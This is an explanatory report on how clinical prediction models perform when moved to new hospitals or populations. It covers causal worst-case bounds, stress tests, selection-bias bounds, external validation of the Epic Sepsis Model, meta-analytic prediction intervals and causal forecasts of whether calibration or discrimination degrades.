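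Neural-TR stopped short of the true maximum for two of the three models in the table. This is a serious limitation for a safety guarantee, because a search that finds a target with 90% error proves only that the worst case is at least that bad. The paper's theorem guarantees a valid upper bound only with unlimited source data and a search that reaches the maximum. *Consistency of Neural Causal Partial Identification* (2024) proves that neural estimates of such bounds may fail to approach the right answer as data accumulate, even when the data determine the answer uniquely, unless the researcher restricts the networks, for example by limiting how steeply their outputs can change.

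Newer methods may reduce the problem. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) solves a series of problems with different penalties for mismatching the data, then extrapolates to the answer with no mismatch. In simulations, this was consistently more accurate than the other neural methods tested, but it works only for variables with finitely many values. For a problem as small as the drug example, the linear programme is still better.

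### Coloured digits

The paper's most realistic test uses handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, coloured red or green. The model predicts whether each digit is at least five. Red goes with "five or more" 90% of the time in one source setting and 80% in the other, so a model that used only colour would be wrong 10% and 20% of the time. A selection node points to colour because the rule for colouring the digits may differ in the target.

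Here the target error is

R* = Σ_y P(y) Σ_c P*(c | y) P(error | c, y)

where y is the label and c the colour. The source data supply everything except P*(c | y), the new colouring rule. The worst rule gives every image with a given label whichever colour the model handles worse. An analyst who knew the colours could therefore find the worst case without a neural network, by splitting a source test set into four groups and looking up the error rate in each.

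| Training method | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both sources | about 0.95 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 0.65 |
| Ordinary digits without colour | 0.25 |

Random guessing would have an error rate of 0.50. *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) trains a model to minimise its error in the source setting where it does worst. This protects against any mixture of the sources, but no mixture of 90% and 80% agreement produces a target where the colours are reversed. *IRM* looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every source. It relied less on colour here but didn't ignore it. These worst-case errors are much higher than those usually published for both methods because benchmarks test on one fixed target, whereas Neural-TR builds a target to make each model fail. The colour-blind model still has an error rate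 of 0.25 because the standard version of this dataset deliberately gives a quarter of the images a wrong label.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also use Neural-TR to train models, in a procedure called *causal robust optimisation*. It alternates between finding the worst target for the current model and retraining the model on all the bad targets found so far. It stops when a new target raises the error by no more than a small chosen amount. On the digits, the first generated target linked green to "five or more". The retrained model relied on that link, so its worst-case error rose to nearly 1, in a target with the colours swapped. After training on both datasets, the next model ignored colour and reached a worst-case error of 0.25, the lowest possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with group DRO and IRM isn't fair, because neither method had access to the diagram.

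### Finding the worst patients in existing data

A compatible worst case can be far too pessimistic because it allows any new mechanism. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) proposes a milder stress test for someone, such as a regulator, who has a finished model and one test dataset. The user names the *mutable* variables, whose distribution may change, and the *immutable* ones, whose distribution must stay fixed. The method then looks for the subset of the data, of a chosen size, on which the model performs worst.

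Suppose that a model errs on 25% of patients who had a certain blood test and 5% of the rest, and that doctors order the test for 10% of patients in every age group. The overall error rate is 7%. The half of patients on whom the model does worst includes everyone who was tested. They make up 20% of that half, so its error rate is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%. The worst tenth consists entirely of tested patients, so its error rate is 25%. Age is immutable here, so the method must keep the same share of every age group. Otherwise it might select the oldest patients, and the result would not measure the effect of a change in test ordering.

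With s for the share kept, the worst-case risk is

R_s = max E[ h · μ ] / s,  subject to E[ h | immutable variables ] = s

where μ is the average loss for given values of the mutable and immutable variables, and h, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of such cases that the method keeps. The share s also limits the size of the change: keeping half the patients means that no value of the mutable variables can become more than twice as common among otherwise similar patients.

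Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the test to a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A, with 10,000 patients held out for the stress test. The mutable variable was whether doctors ordered a laboratory test, while demographics and sepsis status were immutable.

They then checked the result at Hospital B, which had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at Hospital A. The worst 39% of the Hospital A sample also had a 23% ordering rate, so the researchers expected accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than in this subsample, their estimated worst case. Accuracy at Hospital B was lower than at Hospital A and roughly equal to the estimated worst case, well within the 95% confidence interval. This tested a forecast against real outcomes, but at only one hospital, from the same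 health network. The close match was also partly luck, because the method allowed for accuracy at Hospital B to be much higher than the worst case.

The stress test also suggested that the model is likely to do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, because it did worst in subsamples where having the test was only weakly related to having sepsis. Even so, doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly, and the model significantly outperformed qSOFA, a simple bedside warning score, in the worst subsamples of every size. A second model, trained with the surgery estimator, held up better than the ordinary one, and the difference was significant when the subsample was a tenth of the data or less.

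However, accuracy is a weak measure for this purpose. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never raised an alarm would be 97.9% accurate, and it would be equally accurate in every subsample because sepsis status is immutable. A hospital would want to repeat the test with a loss that penalises missed cases heavily.

The method also can't test a model on situations that are missing from the data. The paper's example is intensive care, where things happen that never happen in an emergency department. Estimates for small subsamples are also noisy, and the software may smooth over a rare group with very high error, which makes the worst case look better than it is.

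### Patients who never reach the dataset

Failure can also occur because some people are less likely than others to enter the source data. A hospital's records cover only people who went there, and going there may depend on income, insurance or disability. If a developer knew the distribution of all these variables in the wider population, reweighting the records would solve the problem. But often a census or registry gives the full distribution of a few of them and only averages for the rest.

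Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, derive a bound for this situation:

R* ≤ E_S[ w · φ · ℓ ]

The average is over patients in the source data, and ℓ is the model's loss. The weight w corrects for the selection variables the developer can observe in both populations, and the factor φ accounts for the other selection variables. For each combination of inputs and outcome, φ is the combination's highest probability in any group, divided by its average probability among source patients with the same observed selection variables.

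For instance, suppose employment affects who enters the data, and nobody knows how employment is distributed in the target.

| | Employed | Not employed | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 1% | 15% | 15% |
| False alarms | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| All errors | 11% | 20% | 25% (the sum of the two above) |

The true error rate must be between 11% and 20%, whatever the employment rate. The bound of 25% is valid but not tight, because it takes the worse group separately for each kind of error.

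The method depends on a guess at the remaining selection variables, made by checking which variables must be reweighted to reproduce the target's known averages. It also assumes that, among people with the same values of the selection variables, entering the dataset is unrelated to the inputs and the outcome. In the previous section's terms, selection nodes may point to the selection variables but not to the disease. The method also requires the same overlap between source and target as the transport formula does.

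Liu and colleagues tested the bound by simulating biased selection from All of Us, an American health research programme, so that they knew the true loss in the full group. The bound held in 97% of tests, if tiny shortfalls count as successes, compared with 82% for the best alternative. The comparison is unfair to the alternatives, which are reweighting methods that aim at the true value, not above it. The bound can still be too low when the dataset is small or the selection is severe, so it is not a guarantee.

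The researchers measured performance by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. The bound was 0.06 above the true loss on average, and no more than 0.17 above it in 95% of tests. A difference of 0.17 is roughly that between giving the true outcome a probability of 80% and giving it 67%. A bound this close is useful for many decisions, though perhaps not for choosing between two similar models.

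They also estimated how much worse models trained on MIMIC-IV, a dataset from a single Boston hospital, would do on the All of Us population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the estimates were close to the true losses. For deaths in hospital, the bound predicted some loss of performance, but nobody could check this because All of Us doesn't record the outcome.

### When a bound is tight enough to use

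Whether a bound is tight enough depends on the decision. Suppose a hospital will accept an error rate of up to 15%. In the artificial example, it can accept the model that uses Z, because that model's error rate never exceeds 10%. It can also reject the model that uses only the ten causes, because that model's error rate is 20% in every compatible target. If 20% were only the worst case, it wouldn't justify rejection, because the model might do much better in practice.

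In the drug example, the compatible error rates run from 0% to 96%, which settles nothing. By the definition in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), a causal effect is partially transportable if the data and diagram give it any range narrower than 0 to 1. A range of 0 to 0.96 would pass that test, so the label doesn't mean that a bound is useful. (Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use bounds of this kind to rule out actions that an agent would otherwise have to try.)

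Even a bound too wide to be useful can show what to find out next. The worst case in the drug example arises only if doctors give the drug just to people who would recover anyway. If a clinician can rule that out, the analyst can add that as a constraint and recompute the bound. If nobody can, the hospital could check the outcomes of 100 of its own patients, which would measure an error rate of 20% to within about 8 percentage points. When the mechanism for the outcome itself is new, such data may be necessary. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that in this case the source data don't help a model learn the new mechanism, and the model's accuracy depends on how many labelled cases it has from the target.

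The stress test and the selection-bias bound have each been checked a few times on real hospital data, but Neural-TR has been tested only on simulated data or digits that the researchers coloured themselves, so the diagram was correct by construction. These tests show what the algorithm can do with the right diagram, but not whether a hospital could draw one. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that needing a diagram restricts the method to a narrow class of problems, and that images and text are hard to describe in causal terms. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) searched the literature up to September 2023 for methods of building clinical models that carry over to new populations. They found only 18 relevant papers, some on minimising worst-case risk, and noted that developers rarely use these methods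 in practice.

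## What has external validation in medicine taught about where models break?

Medical researchers have long tested finished prediction models on patients from other hospitals and later years. They have found that a model's probabilities usually become inaccurate before its ranking of patients does, and that performance varies so much between hospitals that one good result is weak evidence about the next hospital. Neither finding required a causal diagram. With results from enough hospitals, a statistician can forecast the range in which a new hospital's result will probably fall.

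### How researchers test a finished model

Before releasing a model, developers should carry out an *internal validation*, a test on the population that supplied the training data. Many split the data at random, but Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against it. Splitting a small dataset leaves too little data to build or test the model, and testing on part of a large one adds almost no new information. They prefer methods that reuse all the data, such as cross-validation, which divides the patients into perhaps ten groups and holds out each in turn. These methods can detect overfitting, where a model has learned the quirks of particular patients, but they can't measure how well the model will perform on other populations.

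External validation tests a model on new patients. *Temporal validation* takes them from the same place at a later time, and *geographic validation* takes them from other hospitals or countries. Riley, Archer and colleagues stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024) that researchers must apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, because refitting it to the new data would test a different model. The new patients should also resemble the people doctors will use the model on. For example, UK Biobank, a research cohort of people aged 40 to 69, can't show how well a model works for 80-year-olds.

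Riley and colleagues illustrate the measurements with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built it on 2,188 patients from the western United States and applied it to 38,642 others from the same research dataset. The AUC was 0.81, and the number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. But the model overestimated the risk for the sickest patients, those with a predicted risk above 20%. The *calibration slope*, which was 0.72 for this model, measures this kind of error. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.5, for example, if the model put one patient's odds of dying at four times another's, the real ratio would be about two.

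A validation study needs enough people who fall ill, however many patients it has in total. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. For a disease that affects 3% of patients, that means testing the model on 3,300 to 6,700 people. With 100 cases, a measured AUC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.81. With 20 cases, the interval is about 0.62 to 0.88, so the model could be poor or very good.

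Two documents set the standards for such studies. TRIPOD is a guideline for reporting how researchers built and tested a model, in enough detail for others to judge it. PROBAST is a checklist for spotting bias. Its questions include whether every input will be available when doctors use the model, and whether researchers determined the outcome without knowing the inputs.

### What a good result means

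A model may do well on new patients only because they resemble the patients used to develop it. According to Riley and colleagues, Thomas Debray and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers first measure how similar the two samples are. A good result on a similar sample shows *reproducibility*, meaning that the model works on more patients of the same kind, while a good result on a different sample shows *transportability*.

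Researchers can measure the resemblance by training a second model to guess which of the two datasets a patient came from. If the second model's AUC is near 0.5, the patients are indistinguishable on the recorded variables, and if it is 0.9, they are very different. Researchers can also compare the average and spread of the original model's predicted risks in the two datasets, since a narrower spread lowers that model's AUC even if its predictions stay accurate.

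Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The models' median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in data from clinical trials, which often admit a narrow range of patients. Adjusting for differences in the patients raised the figure to 0.68, so the narrower range of patients accounted for a third of the fall. The rest came from something else, such as overfitting or a changed relation between inputs and outcome.

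However, comparing recorded variables can miss the difference that matters. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a model trained to find hip fractures in X-rays, which had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test split. When researchers compared fracture patients with others of the same age, sex, weight and so on, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the doctor's order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill came from how the hospital had handled the patient. A new hospital could have very similar patients but assign them to scanners differently.

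### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure in external validation is Epic Systems' model for detecting sepsis. Epic, which supplies electronic record software to a large share of American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

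In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations there. Its AUC was 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. Doctors had already treated many of the patients it correctly flagged, so it caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

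In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 mainly by differences in how sepsis was defined. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals and patients. Because the two figures measure different things, we can't tell from them how much of the gap came from using the model on Michigan's patients.

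A later study removed this ambiguity by testing the model at nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. The AUCs, which Patel and colleagues obtained from the researchers, ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that in sicker patients, sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems.

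A hospital's sepsis rate alone is a poor guide to how well the model will perform there. The AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. But among the five hospitals in between, the one with the highest sepsis rate also had the highest AUC (0.70).

### Forecasting the next hospital from the last ones

Patel and colleagues combined the nine hospitals with two studies from Michigan and found an average AUC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That interval describes only the uncertainty in the average across hospitals. Predicting the model's AUC at a twelfth hospital requires a *prediction interval*, which also accounts for differences between hospitals.

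Both intervals come from a random-effects meta-analysis, which treats each hospital's true AUC as a draw from a common distribution. If m is the estimated mean, SE its standard error and τ the standard deviation between hospitals, then

confidence interval for the mean = m ± t · SE

prediction interval for a new hospital = m ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

where t is a multiplier that depends on the number of hospitals, about 2.31 for ten. Suppose that ten hospitals have a mean AUC of 0.75, with τ = 0.05 and SE = 0.017. The mean is then between 0.71 and 0.79, but the forecast for an eleventh hospital is 0.63 to 0.87. Testing the model at more hospitals helps only up to a point. With 100 hospitals and the same τ, the interval for the mean would shrink to 0.74 to 0.76, while the forecast for the next hospital would still run from 0.65 to 0.85.

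Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting deaths of hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries.

| Measure | Average | 95% prediction interval | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 1 |
| Observed deaths divided by predicted deaths | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 | 1 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 1 |

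The second row is almost useless to a new hospital, because deaths there could be anywhere from a quarter of the predicted number to nearly double it. The third row is a much better forecast. The whole interval for the slope lies well below 1, so the new hospital should expect the predictions to be too extreme and could correct for that in advance. If the slope there turned out to be 0.9, the forecast would be wrong.

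Developers can produce such a forecast before releasing a model if they have data from several hospitals. In *internal-external cross-validation*, they build the model on data from all the hospitals but one, test it on that one, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. They then put the results into the formula above.

The method needs no causal diagram, but it assumes that the new hospital is like a random draw from the same collection of hospitals. This can go wrong, as the Epic Sepsis Model shows. Its eleven AUCs give a prediction interval of about 0.50 to 0.80, but they represent only two organisations, with nine from one network and two from the University of Michigan. Other results fall slightly outside the interval. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) cites external validations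 with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the same model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems. The interval also didn't allow for some of these studies defining sepsis differently.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of algorithm, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. This time the independent results were about as good as Epic's, and the new version beat the old one at all four systems.

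| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model again did better where sepsis was rarer, so someone who had read the nine-hospital study could have predicted roughly which health systems would have the lower AUCs. The alert thresholds would have been harder to predict. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, so Michigan would have missed more than the intended 40% if it had copied Emory's threshold. All four health systems had retrained the model on their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well the model works as delivered. Michigan's result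 also leaves out 30% of its sepsis patients, who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when judged by whether each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. They argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it counts only the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. The AUC fell to 0.53 when they simulated silencing repeat alerts for some hours, as hospitals often do.

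The definition of sepsis can change a model's measured AUC almost as much as the choice of hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters in one Massachusetts hospital system. The AUC was 0.85 under the definition that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, 0.89 under the one common in clinical research, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality reporting. The patients and the model's scores were the same in each case, yet the AUC varied by 0.09, nearly as much as it did between Michigan and MetroHealth. Anyone forecasting an AUC therefore has to specify how researchers will define the disease and which scores they will count.

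### Why one good test doesn't last

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can ever declare a prediction model valid, because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. In one study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormone therapy varied from about 0% to 20% between clinicians, partly because some asked more thoroughly than others. A model trained on less accurate measurements can even perform worse when given more accurate ones.

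EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is a clear example of change over time. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, almost three times the actual rate of 2.8%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing error in predicted death rates.

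On this view, a single external validation shows only how a model performed in one place at one time. Van Calster and colleagues grant that good results from dozens of varied sites would be reassuring, but they would not guarantee good performance at the next site. They also question some journals' requirement that every paper introducing a model include an external validation, because it tempts researchers to report one favourable site. Collins and colleagues agree, and would rather see developers use all their data to build the model and use internal-external cross-validation to check how its performance varies between hospitals.

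Alexey Youssef and colleagues went further in 2023 and proposed replacing external validation with *recurring local validation*, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and keeps testing it afterwards. These tests show whether the model works at that hospital now, which is what the hospital cares about most. Much of the idea is uncontroversial. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model and monitoring afterwards, and the Epic studies end with similar advice.

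Researchers disagree about whether local validation can replace external validation. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, accept that validation should never stop, but they want more external studies. They argue that without such studies, nobody can compile systematic reviews, and developers' claims go unchecked. They suggest that researchers with small datasets test an existing model before building another.

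The argument for keeping external validation is strongest for hospitals that can't test a model well themselves. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 3% sees 60 sepsis cases a year, so it would need 20 to 40 months to collect the recommended 100 to 200. Until then, the model's record at other hospitals is the best evidence it has, as it is for a hospital deciding whether to buy a model.

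Repeated local testing can also mislead a hospital once doctors act on a model's warnings. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 20 patients fall ill, so in the yearly check the model will have predicted twice as many cases as occurred. If the hospital then lowers the predictions to 20%, doctors may stop treating patients who were benefiting from the treatment. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the sepsis model with its scores hidden from clinicians, but a hospital can't easily do that with a model already in use.

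### How often anyone checks

External validation is becoming more common but is still the exception. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers on clinical prediction models for descriptions of external validation. They found them in one of 33 papers from 2001 (3%) and 604 of 4,354 from 2025 (13.9%). The automatic search somewhat overcounted. Of 90 matching papers from 2021 that they read in full, 19% only discussed external validation as future work, and just 56% both attempted it and said specifically what kind of transfer they were testing.

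Reviews of particular diseases have similar findings. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found external validation in 14 of 47 studies of intensive-care patients. The results varied widely. One model's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.66 on outside data, another's fell from 0.90 to 0.89, and a third's rose from 0.94 to 0.95. A fourth model had an AUC of 0.80 on internal data, 0.76 on one outside dataset and 0.68 on another, so its developers would have reported a small or large drop depending on which outside dataset they had.

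Calibration has failed often enough to deserve more attention than it gets. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies, of which 24 reported an internal AUC or similar figure, 15 reported calibration, and 12 reported an external AUC. Tests on later patients can be even rarer. The 2026 review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covered 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease, of which 21 included an external validation and none included a separate temporal one.

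## Have causal forecasts of clinical performance come true?

Causal forecasts of clinical performance have only partly come true, and the evidence is limited. Published validations support half of one causal forecast, about whether a model's discrimination or its calibration will change in a new setting. Nobody appears to have registered such a forecast in advance and then checked it at a real hospital.

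Validation studies have found that calibration usually fails before discrimination does. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025), which of the two fails should depend on whether the model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects.

### Causes, effects and case-mix

*Case-mix* is the make-up of the patients seen in a setting. Van Amsterdam defines a change in case-mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the mechanism that turns causes into effects stays the same.

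Prognosis often means predicting an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A change in case-mix, such as a specialist clinic's larger share of high-risk patients, is then a covariate shift. Probabilities that were correct before the shift stay correct, but the AUC changes, as in the earlier example of a model with two scores.

Diagnosis often means predicting a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. A new case-mix is then a label shift, meaning that it changes how common the disease is but not how it presents, so the model's AUC should stay the same but its predicted probabilities should become miscalibrated.

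For example, suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of ill people) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of well people). If 20% of 1,000 people are ill, it flags 160 ill people and 80 well people, so its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who are ill, is 67%. If only 5% are ill, it flags 40 ill people and 95 well people, and the positive predictive value drops to 30%. The test's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but a doctor who still reads a positive result as a 67% chance of disease will overestimate the risk more than twofold.

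Both results have short proofs. For diagnosis, let f(X) be the model's score and τ the threshold above which it calls a patient ill. Then

sensitivity = P(f(X) > τ | Y = 1),  specificity = P(f(X) ≤ τ | Y = 0)

The first is calculated only from ill patients and the second only from well ones. If the disease becomes rarer but produces the same symptoms, neither changes at any threshold. The AUC depends only on these two quantities, so it doesn't change either.

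For prognosis, let

ξ(x) = | f(x) − P(Y = 1 | x) |

be the error in the model's probability for patients with inputs x. The model's calibration error in a setting is the average of ξ over the patients there. If the model gives every kind of patient the right probability, ξ is always zero, and an average of zeros is zero whatever the mix. This proof requires the two settings to overlap, and the probabilities to be exactly right for every kind of patient to begin with.

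Van Amsterdam illustrates the theory with simulated patients in a screening programme, a family practice and a hospital. With the chosen simulation parameters, the diagnostic model's AUC is 0.76 in all three places, while the best possible AUC for the prognostic model is 0.70, 0.65 and 0.61 respectively. In a third case, the predictor and the outcome share a cause. For example, yellow fingers can help to predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, and if smoking becomes less common, both calibration and discrimination can change.

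If the theory is right, a change in a prognostic model's AUC would be no cause for alarm, but a marked change in its calibration would be worth investigating. If neither measure changed at a new hospital, that would be weaker evidence of robustness than if only one changed, because it would suggest that the two hospitals' patients were too similar to test the model properly.

### A check against 1,170 validations

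Van Amsterdam tested the half of the theory that concerns discrimination, using a public registry of prediction models for cardiovascular disease. The data covered 1,170 external validations of 342 models. For each validation, van Amsterdam calculated the relative change in AUC,

δ = (AUC₁ − AUC₀) / (AUC₀ − 0.5)

where AUC₀ comes from the original study and AUC₁ from the validation. A fall from 0.80 to 0.74, for instance, gives −20%. If diagnostic models always predicted causes from effects and nothing but case-mix changed, δ would be zero for them, apart from chance. In practice it should at least vary less for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones.

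It did. The variance of δ was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 15.1.

That is a large difference in the predicted direction, but it includes only 16 validations of diagnostic models, covering 11 models. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow. It matches the standard formula for comparing two variances, which assumes that all validations are independent, but validations of the same model share the same AUC₀.

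Dividing by AUC₀ − 0.5 may also exaggerate the difference. A fall of 0.05 is a relative change of 12.5% for a model that started at 0.90, but 33% for one that started at 0.65. If the diagnostic models started at about 0.90 and the prognostic ones at about 0.65, the same absolute changes would make the variance of the relative change about seven times as large for the prognostic models.

The classification is crude too, as van Amsterdam acknowledges. Many diagnostic models use age, which is a cause of disease, not a symptom. The registry had no usable figures on calibration, so the other half of the theory remains untested. The validations also already existed when van Amsterdam analysed them. The theorems determine the predicted direction of the result, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the data, but the measure and categories could still have been chosen to fit.

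### The spectrum effect

Doctors have known for decades that a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between settings, which they call the *spectrum effect*. Under the theory, neither should change when only the disease rate does. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare.

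Reviews of diagnostic studies broadly agree that sensitivity and specificity can vary with disease prevalence. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found a statistically significant effect of prevalence on sensitivity or specificity in 8 meta-analyses, 35% of those they examined. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. In a large sample of diagnostic studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

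A likely reason is that the disease rate seldom changes alone. Hospital patients with a disease tend to have more advanced cases, which are easier to detect, and those without it often have conditions that resemble it. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) explains this in causal terms. A test comes out positive if a person has the disease or something that mimics it, and also has whatever else a positive result requires. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same only under the strong assumption that these other factors are equally common in both places.

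Suppose that the test in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% where only 5% of people are ill. Its positive predictive value there is 42%, so the forecast of 30% would have been too low. But the AUC, which for a test with only two results is the average of sensitivity and specificity, only falls from 0.85 to 0.825. The spectrum effect therefore contradicts the claim that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed more clearly than it contradicts the claim van Amsterdam tested, which was about the AUC.

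The Epic Sepsis Model is meant to detect sepsis largely from its signs, yet even its AUC differed widely between hospitals in the same network.

### Causes outside the model

The weak point of a prognostic model is the causes it leaves out. Sadatsafavi and colleagues show this with the gene variant APOE ε4, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In their simplified account, a person develops the disease only if a necessary factor is present together with either the variant or an alternative cause. A carrier's risk is therefore the frequency of the necessary factor, and a non-carrier's risk is that frequency multiplied by the frequency of the alternative cause.

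In the original population, 25% of people carry the variant, 30% have the necessary factor and 15% have the alternative cause. In the new population, the figures are 30%, 40% and 20%. The share who develop the disease rises from 10.9% to 17.6%. The table compares three ways to forecast the risks when a forecaster knows this new rate but not the frequencies that produce it.

| | Carriers' risk | Non-carriers' risk |
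|---|---|---|
| Original population | 30% | 4.5% |
| Forecast if risks carry over | 30% | 4.5% |
| Forecast if sensitivity and specificity carry over | 43% | 7.6% |
| Forecast if all three causes shift equally (by the same odds ratio) | 38% | 7.7% |
| True risks in the new population | 40% | 8% |

The first forecast, the worst here, is equivalent to using a risk equation unchanged in a new country. It is right only if the populations differ only in how many people carry the variant. The third forecast does best, but the example favors it because all three causes become more common. Sadatsafavi and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several scenarios, and no method was best in every scenario. Their study is entirely theoretical and doesn't show which scenario is typical of real populations.

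Real prognostic models do lose calibration. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compared groups of patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. Calibration varied substantially with how closely the training patients matched the test patients. The paper suggests that differences in standards of care and in unmeasured risk factors may explain this.

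EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, is an even clearer case. It is a prognostic model, so its calibration should have held while its AUC changed. Instead, its AUC held up while its predicted death rates drifted far above the actual ones. This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies only when the mechanism stays the same, because surgical care had presumably improved. But a forecaster who didn't know about that improvement would have made the wrong forecast.

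One remedy is to calculate how the forecast would change if the mechanism did differ. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, multiply the odds of the outcome by e^η for every patient in the target, then recompute the model's expected loss. With η = 0, patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both settings. Researchers can't estimate η from the data, but they can narrow its range by specifying a plausible range for the disease rate in the target.

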